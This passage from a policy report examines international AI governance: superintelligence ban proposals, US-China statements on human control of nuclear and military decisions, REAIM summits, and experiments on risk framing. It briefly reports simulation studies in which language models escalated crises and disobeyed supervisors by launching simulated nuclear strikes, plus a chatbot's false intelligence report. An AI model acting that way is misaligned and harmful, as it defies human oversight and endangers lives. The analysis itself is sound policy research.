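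The frontier AI summits look like a parallel process for a different risk. If differing risk priorities had redirected talks from weapons to frontier AI, a failed weapons proposal should have reappeared at the summits with many of the same sponsors, but none did. Supporters of a weapons treaty kept pursuing it in Geneva and New York, and Britain designed the Bletchley summit around other subjects from the start.

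The signatures give slightly more support to the idea that the two concerns compete. Two of the nine governments that signed in Paris (22%), Japan and Britain, openly opposed a binding ban on autonomous weapons in January 2026, compared with 9 of the other 119 CCW members (8%). A gap this large would appear by chance about one time in six, and both countries are close American allies, which alone could explain their position on weapons. France, the host, is a counterexample because it had joined the October call for a mandate to negotiate a weapons treaty a few weeks before it gathered signatures for the Paris declaration.

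American opposition is a much better explanation for the lack of a broad treaty in 2025 and 2026. Trump's officials rejected international rules at the UN, and Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vance openly preferred working with AI companies to regulating them. But the Bletchley and Seoul summits also produced only voluntary texts, and the United States signed both under Joe Biden. Britain had no plans for a treaty then, and the scientific evidence was much thinner. American opposition also can't stop other governments from making a treaty among themselves. The nine in Paris could have done so without facing a veto, just as they could on weapons.

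The governments probably held back from a treaty because most leading developers are American or Chinese, so one among nine governments would reach few of them directly. This gives companies unusual influence. Governments wanted their signatures, and having companies sign as equals more or less settles the form of the agreement, because only a voluntary declaration can be signed by both Canada and Anthropic.

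Several of the companies' chief executives asked the Security Council for stronger rules in September, so it would be too simple to say that the companies prevented binding ones. Görgen is more suspicious, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had been meeting since July to set up their own standards body, which would define how to report incidents. Sam Altman reportedly told OpenAI staff that the labs would have to create it without the government. That could be a way to pre-empt regulation, or a reasonable response to a government that refuses to regulate. Either way, companies would write rules that they have asked states to write. Görgen also complains that most of the world was absent from the summits. That applies less to Paris, where Bahrain and Sierra Leone signed, although no Latin American government did.

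The United States could still block an agreement at the G20, since it is a member and the group works by consensus. Britain's plan to move the subject there therefore looks like an attempt to bring the Americans back in. The weapons treaty's supporters, by contrast, are considering the General Assembly because a majority there could proceed without the United States.

### Proposals to prohibit superintelligence

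Campaigners want much more than testing. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, argued on the day of the Security Council meeting that governments should prohibit superintelligence now instead of waiting for another "warning shot" (Miotti, *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, 2026). Aguirre, of the Future of Life Institute, set out demands that a country could meet without a treaty:

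- licences that companies must obtain before they develop or release a system
- criminal liability for executives whose systems cause significant harm
- a halt to the most dangerous capabilities, in particular recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones
- exclusion from the national market of companies that do not comply.

The last of these would give countries without frontier developers some influence over those that have them.

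The most detailed treaty proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California group that has warned about superintelligence for over two decades. In November 2025 its researchers published a draft agreement for a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 computing operations, roughly a twentieth of the estimated total for GPT-4 in 2023, and monitor runs above 10^22. They would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes cheating harder to detect. People could keep using existing models that the parties considered safe.

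Verification would start with the chips. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors would have to be in a monitored facility, where inspectors could check its use. Large training runs are fairly easy to find, whether the limit on computing power is this strict or more modest. The research ban would be much harder to police, since a researcher can improve an algorithm on a laptop. To enforce the ban, MIRI's draft relies partly on whistleblowers and interviews with researchers.

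The proposals differ on when a prohibition would end. A 2025 statement organised by the Future of Life Institute and signed by over 100,000 people would keep the ban until there was broad scientific consensus that superintelligence could be built safely and controllably, and strong public support for building it. *A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan by Miotti and others, aims to prevent superintelligence for 20 years while countries build institutions that could manage it. MIRI would keep its restrictions until development could proceed without catastrophic risk.

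No government appears to have adopted any of these plans or proposed one in a negotiation. Neither the September Call nor the Paris declaration asks for a ban or a cap on training.

A common objection to banning superintelligence is that nobody can say where it begins, so governments would not know what they had banned. Supporters answer that a treaty can restrict measurable things that lead to it, such as computing power. A limit on computing power would be clearer, but it would also stop large models that are harmless, and better algorithms would gradually weaken it. If algorithmic progress cut the computing power needed for a given ability to a third each year, then after five years a fixed cap would allow systems that had once needed 243 times the capped amount. The parties would have to keep lowering the cap or stop research into better algorithms, which is why MIRI's draft agreement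 does more than cap computing power. MIRI's researchers concede that advances in AI could still make the agreement less effective.

Another objection is that a ban would delay medical and scientific advances that more capable AI might bring, and that inspectors would need access to data centres that hold commercial and military secrets. Supporters reply that existing systems could still do a great deal of good, and that the world could recover from a delay but not from a permanent loss of control. This is persuasive if the danger is fairly likely, but much less so if it is remote, and the UN panel gave no probability. A prohibition meant to be temporary could also last indefinitely, because scientists may never reach a consensus that something without precedent is safe. A fixed term would avoid that problem but could run out before anyone has solved the safety problem.

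The political objection is that the United States and China would never agree. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports that Trump rejected such calls in early October 2026, despite progress at a summit with Xi Jinping. MIRI's researchers wrote in 2025 that the political will for their proposed agreement did not yet exist.

Supporters of a ban on superintelligence have a better answer to the problem of cheating than campaigners for a weapons treaty do. An army that secretly keeps autonomous weapons gains an advantage over rivals that gave them up, whereas a state that secretly builds a superintelligence it cannot control gains nothing, so it would have a selfish reason to comply. This argument works only if governments believe that they could not control the system. A leader who thinks their own engineers would succeed where a rival's would fail has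 a strong reason to race and to cheat on a ban. Evidence that control is failing at home, such as the American intrusions that OpenAI missed, might therefore help a treaty more than further warnings about the other side's progress.

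## Agreements on military AI and nuclear command that touch both risks

An AI system that helped start a nuclear war would cause battlefield harm on the largest scale, and people would also have lost control of it. A government can therefore want a rule on AI in nuclear command whichever risk it puts first. The United States and China agreed on a principle of this kind in 2024, and by November 2026 American officials said the two had extended it to other military decisions.

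### The Biden-Xi statement of November 2024

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, two months before Biden left office. Reuters' *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024) quotes the White House summary, in which both men agreed that people must keep control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons" and stressed that states should develop military AI prudently. China's summary also included the nuclear point. In a briefing that day, archived by the American Presidency Project, a US official said the two countries had never made this statement before, and presented it as proof that they could manage risk while competing.

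The United States gave up nothing by agreeing, because it had already promised in its 2022 nuclear policy review to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France had made similar promises, and in May 2024 State Department official Paul Dean publicly invited China and Russia to match them. American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva that month.

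The statement was also possible because it was only one sentence about human control, which did not require China to resume nuclear arms control talks or discuss limits on its warheads. China had suspended the talks in July 2024 over American arms sales to Taiwan, and it has long refused to discuss such limits. The political mood also helped. Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima* reproduces the Chinese summary, in which Xi described the relationship over the previous four years as stable on the whole, despite its ups and downs.

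It is harder to tell what China gave up by making the promise. The Pentagon believes that China is moving towards a posture in which it could launch missiles on warning of an attack, before the enemy's warheads land. Chinese leaders would then have only minutes to decide, which makes automation more tempting and a promise to avoid it more valuable. But if they never intended to let software make the decision, they gave up nothing either.

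The statement has no legal force, and neither side can inspect the other's command systems to check compliance. Human control over "the decision" rules out AI launching weapons itself, but AI could still contribute to a nuclear war by giving false information to the people who decide. The American policy of 2022 was broader, since it also covered actions that inform a decision.

False information is the more realistic danger, because armed forces are already building AI into the systems that supply their information. Fujimoto and Benz describe an American programme, Joint All-Domain Command and Control, that uses AI to organise battlefield information and speed up commanders' decisions. One of its five lines of work is to connect nuclear command, control and communications to the programme's network.

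A hypothetical example shows how much can go wrong with a human still in charge. Suppose an AI warning system examines 10,000 events a year and wrongly reports one in a thousand as an attack, producing ten false alarms. If officers catch 99% of them, a false alarm reaches the president once every ten years on average. If the officers come to trust the system and catch only 90%, one reaches the president every year on average. Both cases comply with the Lima statement because a human makes the final decision.

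Some experiments suggest that language models could push leaders towards escalation. Fujimoto and Benz report a 2024 study in which Rivera and colleagues had five models play national leaders in simulated crises. All five escalated early, sometimes suddenly, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear options, though peaceful actions were more common. In a 2025 study of 12 newer models, Xu and colleagues found that models sometimes disobeyed a supervisor's orders by launching simulated nuclear strikes. Both studies used simulations and models that are now old, and nobody has proposed giving a chatbot launch authority. The results are better evidence of what advice such a model might give than of what a real command system would do.

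### US-China talks in 2026

The Geneva talks of 2024 had no second round until Donald Trump took the subject up again. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that the two governments agreed to new talks on AI safety during his visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) credits the visit with making both sides' approach to AI more pragmatic. The first aim American officials described was to stop misuse. In May, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists.

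The talks had turned to AI incidents by 20 September, when Bessent met China's vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York and proposed that each country alert the other to any that threaten national security. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, notes that the two sides kept American controls on chip exports out of the talks. Because the talks excluded the concession China would probably value most, the proposal was not an attempt at issue linkage.

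A military near miss may have added urgency. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese commentary, retells a CNN report from two days before the New York meeting. An analyst in US special operations had used a chatbot that spring to assess a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East, and it wrongly reported that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. Aircraft were already in the air when a senior analyst reread the report and stopped the boarding. The Pentagon declined to comment, and China's foreign ministry said it was not aware of the matter. The commentary presents the incident as the reason for the alert channel, but its only evidence is the order of the dates, and neither government has connected the two. If the account is accurate, the system that failed was an office tool, which no text on autonomous weapons or nuclear launch would cover.

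Xi then visited Washington. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) contrasts his call for safeguards with Trump's resistance to curbs. On 26 September both governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026). The memorandum could matter more in a military emergency than the AI channel, since the Treasury leads on AI for the United States and China has not clearly said who would respond on its side.

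The third meeting of the year was in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, as quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account of the meeting does not mention military decisions.

| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
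|---|---|---|
| Washington, September | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents" | A dialogue on AI and a channel for AI-related incidents; AI must stay under human control |
| Shenzhen, November | Humans must be involved in major military action | Both countries should guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control |

*Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) quotes the White House and embassy summaries used here for the American and Chinese wording in September. The American wording also comes from *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), and the Chinese wording from Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The Chinese wording for November comes from Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*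 (2026).

In Shenzhen the American official talked about war and the Chinese official talked about AI safety in general, roughly the reverse of what their governments' records at the UN suggest. Two leaders may be able to agree on a practice while describing the danger differently, but the difference is also a reason to doubt how much they agreed on. The phrase "AI always remains under human control" could cover armed forces, or it could be the general principle that Chinese diplomats repeat everywhere.

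Bessent's wording is ambiguous. He referred to "any military decisions", then limited the ban on autonomy to "major military actions". Under the narrower version, a general could order an offensive and send a thousand autonomous drones to find their own targets, because a human would have ordered the major action. The agreement would therefore permit most of the weapons that diplomats were arguing about in Geneva. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither government has explained how the agreement would work.

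The alert channel is just as vague. Bessent told reporters before the trip that the two countries would use the dialogue to share methods for testing models and set up direct warnings of serious incidents (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement on who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Huxiu's writer expects the hardest question to be who decides whether an incident is serious, because China would not accept a threshold that Washington sets alone. Neither government appears to have announced that the formal dialogue met in November as planned.

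The Shenzhen meeting overlapped with the last week of the Geneva conference, but nobody took a proposal from Geneva to Shenzhen, and the talks between the two countries grew out of concerns about misuse and incidents. The overlap is therefore weak evidence that the great powers moved the subject from a forum of 128 states to one of two. It does show that the United States could endorse human involvement in military AI while resisting binding rules on the subject.

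### The REAIM summits and the American declaration

Before these talks, governments had tried to agree on military AI as a whole. The REAIM summits cover everything from logistics to targeting, including the decision-support software that the Geneva talks leave out. The table compares the summits' results with a separate declaration that American officials launched at the first summit.

| Text | Endorsing states | United States | China |
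|---|---|---|---|
| Call to Action, The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 | Yes | Yes |
| US political declaration, February 2023, revised that November | 58 by late 2024 | Author | No |
| Blueprint for Action, Seoul, September 2024 | 63 | Yes | No |
| Pathways to Action, A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 of the 85 countries attending | No | No |

None of the four agreements is binding. In The Hague, governments promised little more than to use military AI responsibly and keep discussing it. The Seoul blueprint is more specific. Its signatories want humans to stay in control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear weapons, and they want to stop AI from helping terrorists obtain weapons of mass destruction. In A Coruña, governments affirmed human responsibility for AI-enabled weapons and encouraged clear chains of command, risk assessments, testing and training.

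The American declaration addresses both risks more directly than the summit texts do. Its signatories should review the legality of AI weapons, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, and train operators not to trust the software too readily. These measures would reduce battlefield harm. Signatories should also be able to detect unintended behaviour and switch off a deployed system that shows it, which would guard against loss of control. The first version contained a clause on human control over nuclear weapons, but Biden's officials removed it in November 2023, perhaps because most of the countries they hoped to attract have none.

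Dozens of governments accepted safeguards against both battlefield harm and loss of control in one document, with no sign that they found the two hard to combine. Any conflict between the framings must therefore come from outside the drafting.

The fall from 63 states to 35 is also hard to blame on content, since the A Coruña principles were close to the earlier ones. Delegates there attributed some of the hesitation to tension between the United States and its European allies. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments were caught in a prisoner's dilemma, because they want responsible limits but do not want to bind themselves while adversaries move ahead. That explains reluctance in general, but it explains why more countries were reluctant in 2026 than in 2024 only if the military AI race had intensified, which it arguably had.

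### General Assembly resolutions

The Netherlands and South Korea, hosts of the first two summits, brought a resolution on military AI to the General Assembly in 2024. It affirmed that international law applies to military AI throughout its life cycle, and asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views. The First Committee approved it by 165 votes to 2, with the United States in favour and Russia and North Korea opposed.

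A year later the United States voted against a new version, which again passed easily. It also voted with Russia against the separate resolution on the risks of building AI into nuclear command, control and communications, which passed with only 115 votes in favour.

The United States voted against the resolution on nuclear command. Congress had written the principle of human action in nuclear decisions into law in December 2024, so the United States was not defending a plan to automate them. Unlike the Lima statement, the resolution covered the whole command system, where the Pentagon is adding AI, and gave states without nuclear weapons a say in how the others run theirs. Either difference could explain the no vote, and the vote count alone can't distinguish between them.

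### A shared danger or an easy promise

One reading of these agreements is that rivals cooperate when a danger is narrow and threatens them all, whatever else they disagree about. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026) finds governments converging on four such dangers: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and autonomous systems that their operators cannot reliably control. The Lima and Shenzhen meetings fit this reading well. Washington had further restricted China's access to advanced chips three days before Shenzhen, yet Bessent insisted that the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition". Specialists interviewed in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) also saw room for cooperation on shared weaknesses such as cybersecurity, despite American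 accusations of AI theft.

GCSP's evidence is less helpful on military AI because most of it consists of national laws, draft bills and company frameworks for testing civilian models. Two governments can both require AI laboratories to test their models for biological risks without agreeing on anything about their armies.

*Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI* (Kritski and Almeida, 2026) makes a historical case for the same reading, arguing that fear of extreme harm has often made new rules possible and citing the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention as an example. But the United States had already renounced biological weapons on its own in 1969, after concluding that it did not need them, and the Soviet Union signed the convention and secretly expanded its programme.

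That history supports the opposite reading, that governments sign such texts because they had no plans to do what the texts forbid. Lonergan's description of the 2026 arrangements is consistent with this reading. She says the dialogue and the channel would not restrain either country's AI development or change the balance of power, and nobody would verify or enforce anything. She classes them as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and reduce the risk of accidental escalation.

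An agreement that is easy to make can still be useful. The Moscow-Washington hotline of 1963 limited no weapons, but leaders used it during the 1967 Middle East war to explain what their forces were doing. A hotline helps only if the other side answers, and in February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, therefore want the United States and China to get into the habit of talking before an emergency.

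Neither shared danger nor the ease of the promise is enough to explain who signed what. The United States refused the A Coruña text and the nuclear resolution, although the danger had not shrunk since 2024 and both were easy promises, especially the non-binding summit text. China endorsed the text in The Hague but declined the ones in Seoul and A Coruña, though all three were voluntary. The American pattern changed with the president, and Trump's officials have been far more willing to make promises to Xi than to many governments at once. The wording may have mattered to China, which declined the Seoul text covering the information behind a nuclear decision, then two months later accepted Biden's shorter sentence about the decision alone. This modestly supports the easy-promise explanation, although Xi may simply have preferred to make the promise to an American president.

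Some future evidence could separate the two readings more clearly.

| Observation | If shared danger is the reason | If the promise is merely easy | Evidence by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military plans | Armed forces change a system or cancel a project | Plans stay the same | No public change |
| Wording | It becomes precise and extends to early warning | It stays vague | Extended to "major military actions", undefined, and only in the American account |
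| Incidents | Each side reports its own embarrassing failures | Each side reports only what the other already knows | No reported use of the channel |
| Disputes | Talks continue through a serious quarrel | One side suspends them | The leaders met despite new chip restrictions |

The first row is the hardest to observe because command systems are secret, and a government that quietly dropped a dangerous project might never say so. The lack of public change is therefore only weak evidence that the promise was easy to make. The last row has not had a real test, because chip restrictions are a routine dispute compared with a crisis over Taiwan.

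Incident reports would be the best evidence, because an honest one hurts the government that makes it. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital's network and Washington warned Beijing before anyone there noticed, it would be admitting a fault, exposing a company to blame and revealing something about what American models can do. A government would do that only if it feared the consequences of silence more. OpenAI took weeks to tell Australia, a close American ally, about a similar intrusion.

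An easier test is due in mid-December, when Trump and Xi are expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami. Both governments could include the promise on military decisions in their summaries of the meeting, as they did with the promise on nuclear weapons in 2024.

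## Experiments and surveys on framing and cooperation

Negotiating records show what governments did, but not what they would have done if they had ranked the risks differently. Experiments come closer to showing this. Researchers give randomly assigned groups different descriptions of a danger, so any difference in the groups' average answers comes from the descriptions or from chance. Almost all participants have been members of the public or students, and very few have been legislators.

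### The claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harm

In 2023, the editors of the journal *Nature* wrote, "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, which argues against them, also quotes their view that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the House of Lords took a milder position. It considered fears for human existence exaggerated and did not want them to distract policymakers from cyberattacks, terrorist content and disinformation.

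*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) describes a common argument that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, which then draw attention away from the harm AI already does. The first step could be wrong because the success of ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the fear. The second could be wrong because companies that worry about their brands have reason to deal with present harms however much people talk about extinction.

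Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about existential risks from AI changes what people worry about. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, most of them American and the rest British. Participants read five news headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, immediate harms or benefits, while a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone similar. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of harm, how likely the harm was, and how much it would matter.

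The table shows how much higher or lower ratings were among people who read the existential headlines than in the control group. An asterisk marks differences that remained statistically significant after a correction for the many hypotheses tested.

| Rating | February 2024, 3,000 people | May 2024, 3,000 people | June 2024, 4,800 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* | Not reported | +0.25* |
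| AI can cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18* | Not reported | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | Not reported | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm if it occurs (1 to 10) | Not reported | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the fall of 0.42 in May supports the distraction claim. It narrowly missed significance after the correction (p = 0.051), and the larger sample in June showed no fall. The February result was in the opposite direction, since reading about extinction made people slightly more inclined to believe that AI could also cause immediate harm. Together, these results are good evidence against a large distraction effect in individuals, at least in the minutes after they read the news.

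The study is weaker evidence about governments. The immediate harms it covered were ones such as bias, misinformation and job losses, so the result extends to battlefield harm only by analogy. Its main outcomes were also separate ratings of each risk. A person can rate every risk highly without giving anything up, whereas a foreign ministry has to divide its staff and budget. In a University of Zurich statement, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks "is not automatically occurring at the expense" of attention to present ones. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a commentary on the study, goes further and treats the distraction claim as false.

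No one seems to have published a direct replication. The most relevant challenge concerns institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals, but says they do not settle who sets the agenda, where funding goes or what regulators notice. It contrasts them with work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

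Warnings about extinction may also fail to hold people's attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that concern rises more when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health than when it is extinction. They suggest that people avoid thinking about their own deaths and find it hard to connect extinction with their own lives. If so, these warnings are unlikely to draw much attention away from other issues, and campaigners against superintelligence might do better to talk about problems closer to everyday life.

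### Experiments on autonomous weapons

Public opposition to autonomous weapons depends partly on what people are told about them. In *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (2016), Michael Horowitz surveyed a convenience sample of Americans. Among participants given no context, 48% opposed the weapons, 38% supported them and 15% were unsure. Support was significantly higher among participants who read that the weapons would protect American troops or that they were more effective than the alternatives. Horowitz concluded that it was too early to say that the weapons offend the "public conscience", a standard in the law of war that campaigners had invoked.

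Charli Carpenter's 2013 survey had found majority opposition to autonomous weapons. In *How not to measure the public conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016), Carpenter objected that every scenario favoured the weapons and none mentioned civilian deaths or a robot that turned against its owners. Horowitz replied in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016) that Carpenter had already established the opposition, so the useful question was how firm it was. Bad news about the weapons would probably have increased opposition. Both points are reasonable, and together they suggest that a government could move opinion in either direction by choosing which facts to emphasize.

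The words "killer robots" seem to matter much less than those facts. In 2018, Kevin Young and Carpenter reported an experiment with a representative sample of 1,000 Americans, summarised on the political science site Good Authority. They varied whether the question used that label, and asked half the sample about science fiction films before asking about the weapons. Neither change had a significant effect overall. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed, especially if the film questions came first, but they were a small minority. Supporters of the weapons who blame public opposition on Hollywood or the campaign's name therefore have little evidence.

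The risk of error has a much larger effect. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka (2024), in *Algorithmic Aversion?*, asked 999 Americans to choose between a remote-controlled drone and an autonomous one for a strike on insurgents in a Nigerian village. The researchers varied the stated risk of mistaking civilians for insurgents.

| Information about the risk to civilians | Share choosing the autonomous drone |
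|---|---|
| None | 7% |
| Equal for both drones | About 13% |
| Somewhat higher for the remote-controlled drone | About 61% |
| Much higher for the remote-controlled drone | About 66% |

The first share is as reported, and the others are approximate calculations from the reported odds ratios. The shares changed most when the autonomous drone became slightly safer than the remote-controlled one. Making it much safer had little further effect, so about a third of participants apparently had objections that greater accuracy could not remove. Telling people that officers would be held accountable made no significant difference. In a separate survey of 300 Americans, people given no risk figures guessed that the autonomous drone would misidentify targets 55% of the time, compared with 37% for the remote-controlled one.

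Like Dario Amodei's objection to fully autonomous weapons, this fear of error fits both framings, so an argument against unreliable AI could support both a weapons treaty and rules on frontier models. That argument would weaken as the weapons became more reliable. Horowitz and Maxey (2026), in *Morally opposed?*, argue that the stability of people's views depends on moral conviction and on whether they object to the technology itself or to its results.

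For *Mind over Metal*, Rosendorf, Smetana and two colleagues also tested how information about errors affects support for autonomous weapons in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, information about risk moved opinion similarly in all four countries. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference. Chinese respondents were more supportive overall.

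A survey from January 2026 comes closer to connecting the two risks. In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 9,000 people in nine countries about six military uses of AI, from analysing satellite images to a system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. The last was the least popular in every country. People who expected AI to benefit society were more supportive of military AI, but so were people who considered AI risky. The questions about risk included loss of control over people's lives and threats to humanity's existence.

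That seems to support the idea that people who fear runaway AI care less about weapons, but there are other explanations. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some people see military AI as dangerous and therefore necessary, since rivals will have it too. The risk questions also covered unemployment and voter manipulation, and some respondents may tend to give high scores to everything. Only one of the six uses was fully autonomous killing, so someone could approve of the other five and still want a treaty on autonomous weapons. Because nobody was randomly assigned to worry about AI, the survey cannot show that worry caused the support for military AI.

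### Support for international rules, and the views of legislators

The largest recent experiment on AI rules varied the rules but not the description of the danger. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. Each person repeatedly chose between two proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing or in war. The proposals varied randomly in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies would write the rules, and whether the rules would be national or international.

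Respondents chose proposals that prioritised safety 12 percentage points more often than those that prioritised innovation. The preference for international over national rules was only about a quarter as large, though it was stronger for AI in war than in work or policing. Chinese respondents preferred national rules and Americans had no clear preference, although support for international rules in these two countries would matter most for a treaty. Indians favoured international rules, although their government calls a binding instrument on autonomous weapons premature.

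No published experiment appears to have described AI to one group as a battlefield danger and to another as a system that people might be unable to stop, and then asked both groups about the same treaties. Researchers could do this without much difficulty. Participants could read about a drone strike, about AI agents that escaped their restrictions, about both, or about neither, and then divide a fixed number of diplomats between talks on weapons and talks on frontier AI. If the two concerns compete, people who read about the agents should assign fewer diplomats to the weapons talks. Researchers would need about 1,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in support for a treaty from 55% to 60%.

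Surveys of politicians cannot reach samples that large. An experiment that split 117 legislators into two groups could reliably detect only differences of about 26 points or more. In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) therefore showed two versions of a scenario, in random order, to each of the 117 British members of parliament they surveyed in October 2024. In both versions, Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and threatens to use nuclear weapons if NATO strikes its forces there. In one, Vladimir Putin keeps control of the decision to launch, and in the other, an AI system would launch automatically.

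The members were about nine points less willing to defy the threat when it was automated. Yet they put the chance of a nuclear launch at about 39% in both versions, and did not think accidents significantly more likely with automation. In a survey of 800 members of the British public, by contrast, automation raised the perceived chance of a launch by 12 points and of an accidental one by 13. A second survey of about 1,060 people also found that automation made the threat more believable, but it did not find that people became significantly more willing to back down.

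These experiments are relevant to promises of human control, although they did not cover treaties. If giving up control makes an opponent more likely to retreat, a reckless leader has a reason to do it on purpose. Loss of control would then be a bargaining tool, not only a danger that every government wants to avoid. The evidence for this is mixed, because the legislators became more cautious without finding the threat more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the legislators may have been less certain of their estimates, or may have expected that backing down would be easier to justify to voters.

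### Games about avoiding a shared catastrophe

Economists and biologists have used games with real money to study whether groups will pay to prevent a disaster that would hurt everyone. They designed the best-known of these games with climate change in mind. In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008), Manfred Milinski and colleagues put students into groups of six and gave each student €40. In each of ten rounds, a player could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the group raised €120 in total, the players kept whatever they had left. If it raised less, there was a fixed chance that they would all lose their remaining money.

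A fair share of the target was €20 each. Ten groups played at each level of risk.

| Chance of losing everything if the group falls short | Average earnings if nobody pays | Earnings if everyone pays €20 | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €4 | €20 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €36 | €20 | None |

At a 10% risk, the players were right not to pay, because they could expect to earn more that way. At 90%, they would all have been five times better off paying, yet half the groups still failed. How seriously a government takes loss of control could matter in the same way. A government that puts the chance of disaster at 10% may sensibly refuse a demanding treaty, while one that puts it at 90% badly wants it. But agreeing that the danger is high does not guarantee cooperation, as the failures at 90% show.

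*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) finds a similar condition in a theoretical model, where a moratorium on superintelligence serves a state's own interest once the cost of losing control is high enough relative to the other costs and benefits. It argues that expert warnings, AI summits and safety institutes since 2023 show that governments increasingly perceive this cost. They probably do, but the summits produced only voluntary promises, so governments still seem to perceive a cost well below what the model requires.

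#### Known and uncertain thresholds

In Milinski's game, players knew exactly how much their group needed to contribute. Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg made that amount uncertain for some groups in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), an experiment with 400 students in groups of ten. Each player could contribute up to 20 chips, ten that cost €0.10 each and ten that cost €1 each. Every chip contributed paid each of the ten players €0.05. If the group's contributions fell short of a threshold, each player lost €15. Some groups knew that the threshold was 150 chips. Others knew only that it was between 100 and 200, with every number equally likely.

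Suppose a group of ten players is about to contribute exactly 150 chips, and one player considers holding back a €1 chip. If the threshold is known to be 150, holding it back saves the player €1 but causes the disaster, which costs the player €15.05, so nobody would do it. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, holding back one chip raises the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. That costs the player €0.15 on average, plus €0.05 in lost payments, so the player gains €0.80 by keeping the chip. But the same decision costs the ten players €2 in total. Each player has a reason to hold back, and together they make the disaster far more likely.

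The students behaved much as this arithmetic suggests. Most groups avoided the disaster when the threshold was known, but cooperation collapsed when it was uncertain, even though players could discuss targets and make pledges beforehand. Uncertainty about the size of the loss, which Barrett and Dannenberg varied separately, did not have this effect. In a 2014 follow-up, they narrowed the range of possible thresholds. If the range is only ten chips wide, holding back a chip costs a player €1.55 on average, more than the €1 it saves, and groups with a narrow range often succeeded.

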